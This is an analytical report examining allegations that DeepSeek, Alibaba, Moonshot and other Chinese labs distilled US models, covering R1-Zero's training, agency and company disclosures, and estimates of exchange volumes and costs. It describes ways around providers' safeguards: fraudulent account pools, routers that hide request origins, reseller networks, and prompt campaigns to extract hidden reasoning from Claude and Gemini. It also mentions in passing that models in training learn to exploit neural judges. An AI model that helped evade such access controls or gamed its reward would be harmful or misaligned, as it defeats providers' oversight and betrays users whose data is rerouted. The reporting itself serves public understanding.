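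The allegation combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that DeepSeek collected outputs from OpenAI's models, that it trained on them, and that this made its own models materially more capable. OpenAI can see in its records who collected which outputs, but it can't see what DeepSeek trained on, because the training took place on DeepSeek's computers.

### The first claims and how officials repeated them

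On 28 January 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Much of his answer, which 404 Media quoted, explained what distillation is. Fortune (2025) took Sacks to be referring to evidence held by OpenAI and noted that he gave no details. OpenAI made the same allegation to the Financial Times, but Gizmodo reported that it would not give the newspaper any evidence. AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) also found that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed anything specific.

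Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, as a later Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times recalls. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed in late 2024 that people possibly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. This was the most specific claim of that period, since it gave a time and a method. But neither company published the number of queries, the prompts, or the reason for linking the accounts to DeepSeek.

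In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a US congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. The committee cited testimony from OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025), so its conclusion rested at least partly on the accuser's own account.

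The claim became firmer as people repeated it. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (FDD, February 2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, stated that both OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. Bloomberg had reported only that the two companies were investigating. Two months later, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, testified to the House committee that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), he relied on the committee's own 2025 conclusion and wrote that independent reporting had corroborated it. He cited a Wall Street Journal article about OpenAI's investigation and the Fortune article about Sacks. All of these sources lead back to OpenAI, so they add little to what it had already said.

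### R1-Zero and DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek's best evidence against OpenAI's allegation is R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions. DeepSeek described how it trained R1-Zero when it released R1.

DeepSeek prompted R1-Zero to write out its reasoning and then give an answer. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the code on test cases. The model earned a further reward for putting its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections, but not for reasoning in any particular way. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge the reasoning, because models in training learn to exploit such judges.

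The run lasted 10,400 steps and took a little over eight days on 512 H800 chips. R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training as its scores rose. *DeepSeek-R1* also tracks words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", which tend to appear when a model goes back over its work. By the end, these words were five to seven times as frequent as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. A model that had first been fine-tuned on another model's reasoning traces would probably have shown this habit from the beginning.

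The base model could still have learned from text by OpenAI's models on the web pages in its pretraining data. DeepSeek says those data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. If so, any OpenAI text in them came from models like GPT-4o, which did not write long reasoning traces. DeepSeek's test on an Alibaba model that also predates o1 is further evidence that R1's reasoning did not come from o1's outputs.

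DeepSeek explained its data more fully after peer review. In September 2025, Nature published Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a long supplement. The company made two statements about other models' outputs:

- In the supplement, it wrote that V3's pretraining data consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. It said it had not intentionally added synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining.
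- In correspondence with the referees, it stated that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported.

Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, told the magazine that he could not completely rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought DeepSeek had probably not needed them, based on other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it.

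However, the statement in the supplement covers only pretraining, and the one to the referees covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI. Neither rules out that DeepSeek used GPT-4o's answers to teach V3 to write letters or summarise documents, or that it used another company's model.

R1's training data do not rule this out. Its main fine-tuning set was the one DeepSeek used for the distilled students. DeepSeek says the reasoning examples came from an intermediate version of R1, but it took some of the roughly 200,000 other examples from the set it had used to fine-tune V3. The R1 paper does not give the source of that older set. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also found that DeepSeek had not fully explained how it acquired the data used to turn V3 into R1. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, whose writer also published a critique of the Nature article, objects that the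 article's main text covers the training data in a single sentence.

### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House committee a memo with more detail. In passages quoted by Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters, OpenAI said it had observed "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to query US models and collect their outputs for distillation.

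According to Taipei Times, OpenAI also pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers and said that attempts to extract its models' outputs had become more sophisticated despite its efforts to stop them. Mahmood adds that OpenAI had seen similar activity from several large Chinese developers and some university laboratories. OpenAI said some of them also used its models to filter training data and in place of human raters. Olmo 3's developers used GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 for similar purposes and published the details.

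The memo is stronger evidence than the statements of January 2025. It describes conduct that OpenAI could observe directly, and attributes that conduct to the staff of a named company. Hiding the source of a request also suggests that the sender expected OpenAI to block it. But the passages that Reuters, Bloomberg and Mahmood reproduce don't give the number of accounts, the volume of text or an example of a prompt, and they don't explain how OpenAI connected the accounts to DeepSeek's employees. Anthropic published a count of DeepSeek's exchanges with its Claude models eleven days later.

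The memo also has little to do with the original R1. OpenAI wrote of "ongoing efforts", which Bloomberg took to mean that DeepSeek was collecting outputs to train R1's successor. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, nevertheless treated the older allegation as settled, saying that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". NDTV reported that OpenAI declined to comment on the memo and that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about it.

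OpenAI has a commercial interest in the outcome. DeepSeek offers a service without a subscription that competes with one OpenAI charges for, and OpenAI was asking the government to work with industry on defences against distillation. This interest is a reason to want the records behind the memo, though it doesn't make the memo false.

### The agencies' list of teachers

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) endorsed the accusation in a joint advisory on six Chinese companies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1. They listed 12 American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled "between late 2024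 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3.

Most of those models did not exist when R1 came out. The table below gives each model's release date and the first DeepSeek release at least three weeks after that date, since DeepSeek would have needed time to collect outputs and train on them.

| Model named by the agencies | Released | First DeepSeek release at least three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 or earlier |
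| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 or earlier |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if GPT-4.1 mini | V3 or earlier, or R1 update (May 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Spring 2025 | R1 update (May 2025) |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | R1 update (May 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1 update (May 2025) |
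| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus (September 2025) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus (September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

At most three of the 12 models could have contributed to the January 2025 version of R1. The list also conflicts with the agencies' dates, because Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025.

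The simplest explanation is that the agencies combined observations from different periods and used "R1" and "V3" for all the versions that DeepSeek released under those names. If so, most of the list is plausible as a record of what DeepSeek queried during 2025. It also fits a claim mentioned by FDD that the mid-2025 update of R1 drew on Google's Gemini. But the list would then be very little help in determining how DeepSeek made the model that caused the dispute.

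The three possible teachers for the first R1 are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini, none of which is a reasoning model. The list omits o1, the obvious model to copy, whose full reasoning OpenAI did not show to customers. The agencies' list of copied abilities also omits mathematics and competitive programming, where R1 did best. It includes legal work, creative writing, question answering and "agentic functions". DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines, so agentic training data would have been for a later model.

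The agencies may have seen company records or intelligence that they can't publish. They state the accusation against DeepSeek as fact but call the Chinese government's awareness of the campaigns only "likely", which suggests they were more confident of the accusation. However, they don't say how many queries DeepSeek made, and their DeepSeek entry cites only DeepSeek's own report on V3, as the source for that model's training cost.

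### What the $5.6 million paid for

NSA, CISA and FBI call that cost misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek acquired through distillation. The figure is a calculation in DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which multiplies the chip-hours of the final training run by an assumed rental price:

$$2.8\ \text{million H800 hours} \times \$2\ \text{per hour} \approx \$5.6\ \text{million}$$

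Almost all of those hours went into pretraining. The $5.6 million figure excludes staff, chip purchases, and earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek noted in its report. It also excludes R1's own training, which cost another $294,000, calculated the same way. The figure is therefore not the cost of developing R1 from scratch, whether or not DeepSeek used distillation.

As the price of one training run, the figure is believable. Spread over 2.8 million hours, the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of V3's pretraining come to

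$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{24}}{2.8 \times 10^{6} \times 3600} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP per second}$$

for each chip, or about a third of the H800's maximum speed at 16-bit precision. Developers commonly reach that rate in large training runs. Distilled data would hardly have changed the sum, since DeepSeek still had to process 14.8 trillion tokens on its own chips.

The agencies' objection depends on what they mean by "true cost". If they mean what the data cost DeepSeek, the amount was probably small. R1's main fine-tuning set held about 4.3 billion tokens. If GPT-4o had written all of it, at the list price of $10 per million output tokens, the bill would have been about $43,000. If they mean the cost of developing the teacher model, the amount is far larger, but a customer who buys a model's answers never pays all of it. That cost would count as a hidden subsidy to DeepSeek only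 if the answers contributed much to V3 and R1, which is disputed.

### A model that calls itself ChatGPT

Soon after V3 came out, users noticed that it often said it was ChatGPT. Mahmood treats this as a sign of how much distillation DeepSeek had done, which is a natural but weak inference.

A language model has no built-in record of who made it, so when asked for its name, it gives whatever answer its training has made likely. Since late 2022, people have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations online, many of which include the chatbot's name. A model trained on them may well give the same name unless its developer trains it to give another. Google's Gemini made a similar mistake when users asked in Mandarin, answering that it was a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu.

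The slip would matter more if it were much likelier in a distilled model than in one that had only read the web. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance is 80% for a model fine-tuned on OpenAI's answers and 50% for one that met them only in web pages. Someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance of distillation at

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 62\%$$

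which is not much of a change from 50%. DeepSeek says its web data contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, so the second chance could well be high.

The slip also doesn't show how much distillation took place. Developers can teach a model its name with a small number of examples, and a developer that wanted to hide its use of ChatGPT could delete every answer containing the word "OpenAI" before training, so its model might never make the mistake.

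Mahmood's own estimate of the number of samples is hard to reconcile with this argument. In the same testimony, Mahmood says that DeepSeek's researchers probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples, citing the R1 paper. The paper does mention thousands of examples, in the cold-start set that began R1's training, but according to DeepSeek they came from R1-Zero, and V3 and human annotators cleaned them up. These examples would not explain V3's behaviour anyway, because DeepSeek used them to train R1.

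### Collection, training and capability

DeepSeek almost certainly collected outputs from OpenAI's models, because its own papers report doing so for testing. It compared R1 with GPT-4o, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o to grade answers. Such tests require many automated queries. DeepSeek's procedure for GPQA Diamond was to generate 64 answers to each of the 198 questions, so if it tested GPT-4o the same way, that benchmark alone required 12,672 answers.

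DeepSeek wrote that o1 was hard to access from mainland China, and took o1's scores on the main benchmarks from OpenAI's reports. But it also published o1's results on its own safety test of 1,120 questions, so it must have found some way to query the model. Code that collects outputs, and even a roundabout route to the API, could therefore have been used for evaluation rather than training. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a sample of the prompts, because someone running a benchmark sends the same fixed questions to several models, while someone building a training set needs many different prompts and often asks for the reasoning as well.

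There is no public proof that DeepSeek trained on outputs it had collected through OpenAI's API. DeepSeek admits that V3 was trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, but training on text that others have posted is different from querying a model against its owner's rules. If the original R1 was trained on unauthorised data, the data most plausibly came from V3's ordinary fine-tuning set, part of which DeepSeek reused for R1.

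Test scores give some idea of how much such data could have mattered. The table compares GPT-4o with three DeepSeek models, using the percentage scores reported in *DeepSeek-R1*. Higher is better.

| Test | GPT-4o | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 84.3 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
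| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended answers) | 51.1 | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 16.0 | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |

R1-Zero, which was trained without any example answers, scored nearly as high as R1 in mathematics and higher in science. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, R1's reasoning ability did not depend on OpenAI's outputs.

A teacher model more plausibly helped R1 on the other tests. R1-Zero was bad at following instructions and at general conversation, and R1 improved on it partly by training on example answers, some of which could have come from a GPT model. But DeepSeek also had other ways to improve these abilities. Fine-tuning on the cold-start examples raised the IFEval score from 46.6% to 71.7%, and the last round of RL raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6%. Many companies' models already had these abilities by 2025, so they don't explain why R1 caused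 such alarm.

Other models' outputs may have helped R1 in a less direct way, through pretraining. Because RL needs some early successes, R1-Zero depended on a base model that sometimes guessed right. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that V3's base may have guessed well partly because its web data included other models' outputs. Nobody has measured this effect, which would require training a second V3 without those pages. The effect would also apply to any model trained on the recent web, including American ones.

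R1-Zero is much weaker evidence about DeepSeek's later models. By the spring of 2025, DeepSeek could have queried American models that reasoned at length and worked as agents, including several on the agencies' list. Agentic work was a weak point of R1. Mahmood, who thinks Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, concedes that the resulting speedup is hard to estimate. For the models that followed R1, DeepSeek has published no comparable experiment on reasoning without a teacher, and neither OpenAI nor the agencies have published the records behind their claims.

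## The campaigns reported against Claude and other US models

OpenAI accused DeepSeek without publishing a count of DeepSeek's queries. Anthropic published the first public count on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is roughly one request and the model's answer. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the accounts broke its rules regardless of how the companies used the answers.

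By September, Anthropic's latest counts for five companies totaled about 190 million exchanges. Outsiders have had no way to check these figures. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, describes the earlier figures as allegations by Anthropic rather than independently verified counts.

### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

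| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic linked the traffic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against a rubric, safe answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
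| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%, but DeepSeek's requests were the most varied. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would produce reasoning traces for training. It also used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning. Finally, it asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics, which has little to do with catching up with the frontier.

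Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions. Besides metadata, it used IP addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It did not publish the underlying records, but it disclosed considerably more than OpenAI had, including a count for each company, a list of the abilities sought and the kind of evidence behind each accusation. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out.

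The best evidence that the companies were collecting training data is the repetition in their prompts. Anthropic gave an approximate example, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete reasoning. Any customer might write such a prompt, but variations of this one arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic did not say which company sent them or what share of the 16 million exchanges fitted the pattern.

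Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company collecting training data would want to use the better model immediately, but programmers also switch quickly when one comes out, so the move is weaker evidence of distillation than the repeated prompts.

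### Resellers and their other customers

The companies reached Claude largely through proxy resellers, known in the Chinese market as "transfer stations". A reseller holds many accounts with a US provider, often under false identities, and passes its customers' requests through them for a fee. The provider sees the reseller's account but not the customer behind it. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

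AI laboratories are only some of the resellers' customers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also lists professors, students, technology workers, software developers, hobbyists and smaller resellers. These people want to use Claude and have no legal way to buy it. SCSP therefore warns that a reseller's presence doesn't prove that every customer is distilling.

The number of accounts is a poor measure of a campaign because several companies can use the same account. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To attribute traffic to one company, a provider has to look at the requests themselves.

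Some resellers also save the exchanges that pass through them and sell the transcripts, usually without telling their users. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors and used them for distillation. The users had asked the questions for their own purposes, so a provider that watched only for suspicious prompts would have seen nothing unusual.

According to the same report, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service sells Anthropic and OpenAI models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as a sign that MiniMax built the service to collect customers' exchanges with the models. That may be right, but a reseller that only wanted to make money would also focus on models its customers can't buy elsewhere.

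### Alibaba and the September counts

On 10 June 2026, before a hearing on AI, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee. The letter accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, a Reuters story carried by Euronext. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, citing a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, reported that the operators sought Claude's capabilities in software engineering and agentic reasoning.

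Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. It had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times by 25 June, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). SCSP mentions that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about supplying GPUs.

Chen and Zhang quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and unauthorised use, which his remarks do not address.

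Anthropic published much larger numbers on 10 September, a date given in CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

| Company | Earlier count in 2026 | Count in the September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (June) | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million (February) | 23 million | May to July |
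| DeepSeek | 150,000 (February) | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million (February) | None given | – |
| SenseTime | None | None given | – |

All these figures are lower bounds. The two counts for Alibaba overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. But even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell within the overlap, about 122 million of those in the September figure would be new. Either the traffic rose to an average of about 2.2 million exchanges a day after 5 June, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. SCSP still put the total at 44.8 million in October because it used only the February and June disclosures.

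### Claude's answers to other companies' customers

Much of the newer traffic began with the Chinese companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same with some requests from people using its models inside coding tools such as Claude Code. Both companies also extracted Claude's reasoning to train their own models.

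Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations, then ran them through Claude to produce better training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one model to collect more sessions from foreign developers. It bases this suspicion mainly on timing, since most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending.

Forwarding customers' requests to Claude gave the companies real tasks as well as Claude's answers to them. A laboratory can invent prompts, but it would struggle to invent the range of half-finished software projects that thousands of developers bring. Forwarding also moves the work of answering customers onto Anthropic's chips, which helps a laboratory with few chips even if it never trains on the answers.

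The customers probably did not know that they were in effect sending their data to an American company. One of them, likely affiliated with the Chinese military according to Anthropic, uploaded footage from surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Another exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

These cases also bear on whether a provider can know how its answers are used after it sends them. Anthropic states that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which Anthropic could not have learned from counting requests. But some of the accused companies also used Claude for programming. SenseTime had it write the distillation software and then start and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used it to develop environments for reinforcement learning. Code for such work passes through Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic may have seen direct evidence of training.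 It has not published that code or explained how it linked the activity to particular Qwen models.

### Google's report and the agencies' advisory

Google reported similar attempts on 12 February 2026, the date of OpenAI's memo to Congress. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google inferred from the wide range of tasks in the prompts that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning.

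Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world for such attempts. It named none of them and did not single out China. The only figure it gave, 100,000, is much smaller than Anthropic's, but that many answers with full reasoning would have made a useful dataset. The s1 team got a large gain in mathematics from only 1,000 Gemini answers.

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's September report covers all of these companies except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

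The agencies matched companies with teachers and abilities:

- Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve software engineering and customer-service dialogue, among other things.
- MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 for the reasoning and software skills of its M2 model.
- StepFun used several Claude and GPT-5 models between late 2025 and early 2026 for coding and agentic work in its Step 4 model.
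- Moonshot used models from all four families from mid-2025, including Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3.

The entries for these four companies and DeepSeek contain no logs, sample prompts or counts of exchanges. Moonshot's list of models, like DeepSeek's, needs to be read with care. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs would normally be permitted.

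The agencies' most important claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale mainly shows that a company found the data worth collecting. Testing whether the data was indispensable would require comparing the company's model with one trained without it, and the agencies describe no such comparison. They also say that distillation made development significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't estimate how much time or money it saved.

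China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected the accusation that Chinese companies distil US models. In its first direct response, which concerned Kimi K3, the ministry also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The claim that distillation is widespread in China fits poorly with the ministry's flat denial.

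### From exchanges to training data

An exchange can be a one-word grade or a long programming session, so its value as training data depends on its length. Anthropic has not published the lengths. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects. For the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February, this gives

$$(3.4 + 13) \times 10^{6} \times 10{,}000 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{11}\ \text{tokens}$$

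at the low end and about 4.1 × 10¹¹ at the high end, or roughly 160 to 410 billion tokens. Olmo 3's SFT dataset held about 20 billion, so the two companies would have collected 8 to 20 times as much. Lambert thinks a dataset ten times the size of Olmo's would be very reasonable, and that this much text could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

The text would have been cheap for a company that trains large models. Suppose every token was output and cost $15 per million, the list price for output from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Then

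$$160\ \text{to}\ 410\ \text{billion tokens} \times \$15\ \text{per million} \approx \$2.4\ \text{to}\ \$6.2\ \text{million}$$

The upper figure is close to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported as the cost of training V3. The actual cost could have been higher if the companies used the more expensive Opus models, or lower if much of the text was input, which costs less. The NSA, CISA and FBI also say that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

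The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the computing power Anthropic supplied. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but suppose Claude uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Generating 410 billion tokens at $2N$ operations each then takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP. An H100 running at a tenth of its maximum speed, which is plausible for generating text, would need about 230,000 hours. V3's training took 2.8 million hours on similar chips. So the companies saved a modest amount of chip time on generation, and mainly gained access to a model they could not have run themselves.

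The token estimate could easily be too high, because of how agents work. An agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. Take a session of 40 requests, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. The first request involves 1,000 tokens and the last 40,000, so the average is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 40)}{40} = 20{,}500$$

tokens per exchange. This falls within Lambert's range, but the whole session contains only 40,000 different tokens, or 1,000 per exchange. If all 16.4 million exchanges were like this, they would hold about 16 billion tokens of distinct text, slightly less than Olmo 3's SFT set.

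At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. That is 8% to 21% of the 18 trillion tokens used to pretrain Qwen2.5, and at least 75 times as much as Olmo 3's SFT set. At $15 per million tokens, it would cost between $23 million and $57 million. Alibaba could afford that, but it is hard to see why it would need so much text for fine-tuning. More likely, the exchanges were shorter, they repeated a lot of text, or many of them served other purposes.

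Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu during ten days in June, and says that most of them went into cleaning up reasoning that Zhipu had already taken from Claude. Cleaning a reasoning trace adds to the count of exchanges without adding a training example, so the count can overstate how much training data a laboratory obtained. It can also understate the amount, because it leaves out transcripts that the laboratory bought from someone else.

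### Ordinary use and data collection

A Chinese AI company may query Claude for reasons other than training a model on the answers. Its programmers may want help with their work, and its researchers may want to compare Claude with their own model. Both uses break Anthropic's regional rules and may use the same resellers as a distillation campaign.

Programming with an agent can generate a very large number of exchanges. If an engineer who uses one all day triggers 500, most of them automatic steps such as reading a file or running a test, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 26,000 working days, or the work of 200 engineers over about six months. NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development. They report this alongside the distillation but don't say how many exchanges each accounted for.

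The abilities a company targets don't show whether it is distilling a model or using it normally, either. Anthropic says that MiniMax targeted agentic coding and tool use, but every programmer who works with Claude Code uses both. Lambert noted in Interconnects that Anthropic's February statement did not specify whether the traffic came through the API, the chat app or Claude Code.

The content of the requests is more informative. Anthropic reports that Alibaba's system added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning, and then converted the results into data for SFT. An engineer who wanted a bug fixed would have no reason to do that. The report also says that Alibaba used Claude to build internal infrastructure and research model architectures, so some of its traffic was ordinary engineering work. Anthropic has not published how the 151 million exchanges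 divide between these uses.

The division may not be permanent, because a company can save its engineers' sessions and train on them a year later. Nothing about the original requests would have looked like data collection.

### How much the answers could have helped

Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid progress of the accused laboratories depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it added that it had found significant gains in coding, agentic work and reasoning in its own research, using fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected, but it gave no figures. The s1 and OpenThoughts experiments make such gains believable for a student model with much room to improve. A company whose model already reasons well has less to gain from each example. Anthropic also used the February statement to argue for export controls, so it has an interest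 in attributing Chinese progress to distillation.

In Interconnects, Lambert judged that the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in the February counts would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. He also thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude's grades in a live RL run, because the access was spread over so many accounts. He thought MiniMax's and Moonshot's exchanges could meaningfully improve their models, but he would not call distillation a crucial factor even for them, since adding a teacher's text to the training data often makes the student worse and finding a mixture that works takes research.

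His conclusion about DeepSeek is better supported than the count alone would suggest. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4.3 billion used to turn Qwen and Llama models into strong reasoners. But those models started with little ability to reason at length, while DeepSeek could by then generate reasoning traces with R1 and its successors. Some of its exchanges were also grades or rewritten political questions, which would not have taught a model to solve harder problems.

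The argument that DeepSeek's sample was too small no longer applies to the September figures. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days were about 80 times its February total, and Anthropic says the campaign included a system for extracting the reasoning of Claude Opus, a stronger teacher model than any DeepSeek had. Nobody has shown what effect these exchanges had on any DeepSeek model.

Interconnected, a technology blog separate from Lambert's Interconnects, attributes the campaigns to a shortage of data. Its writer visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026 and found no equivalent of the American companies that pay professionals to write and check training data. One team had tried Chinese vendors but gave up because the quality was poor. The writer argues that independent laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they are desperate for good data,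 while laboratories inside large companies can use data from the parent's other businesses. In the writer's view, losing access to US models would be a temporary setback for the independent laboratories and matter less to the others, and China could build a data industry without much technical difficulty.

The shortage is probably real, but the split between the two groups has not held up. The post apparently predates the news about Alibaba, one of the large companies that should have needed distillation least, which now has by far the highest count. Xiaomi's case suggests why, since it had plenty of conversations with its own users and ran them through Claude anyway. Usage data gives a laboratory realistic questions, but the answers come from the laboratory's own model, and a stronger model can write better ones.

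## Kimi K3 and the narrowing gap with US models

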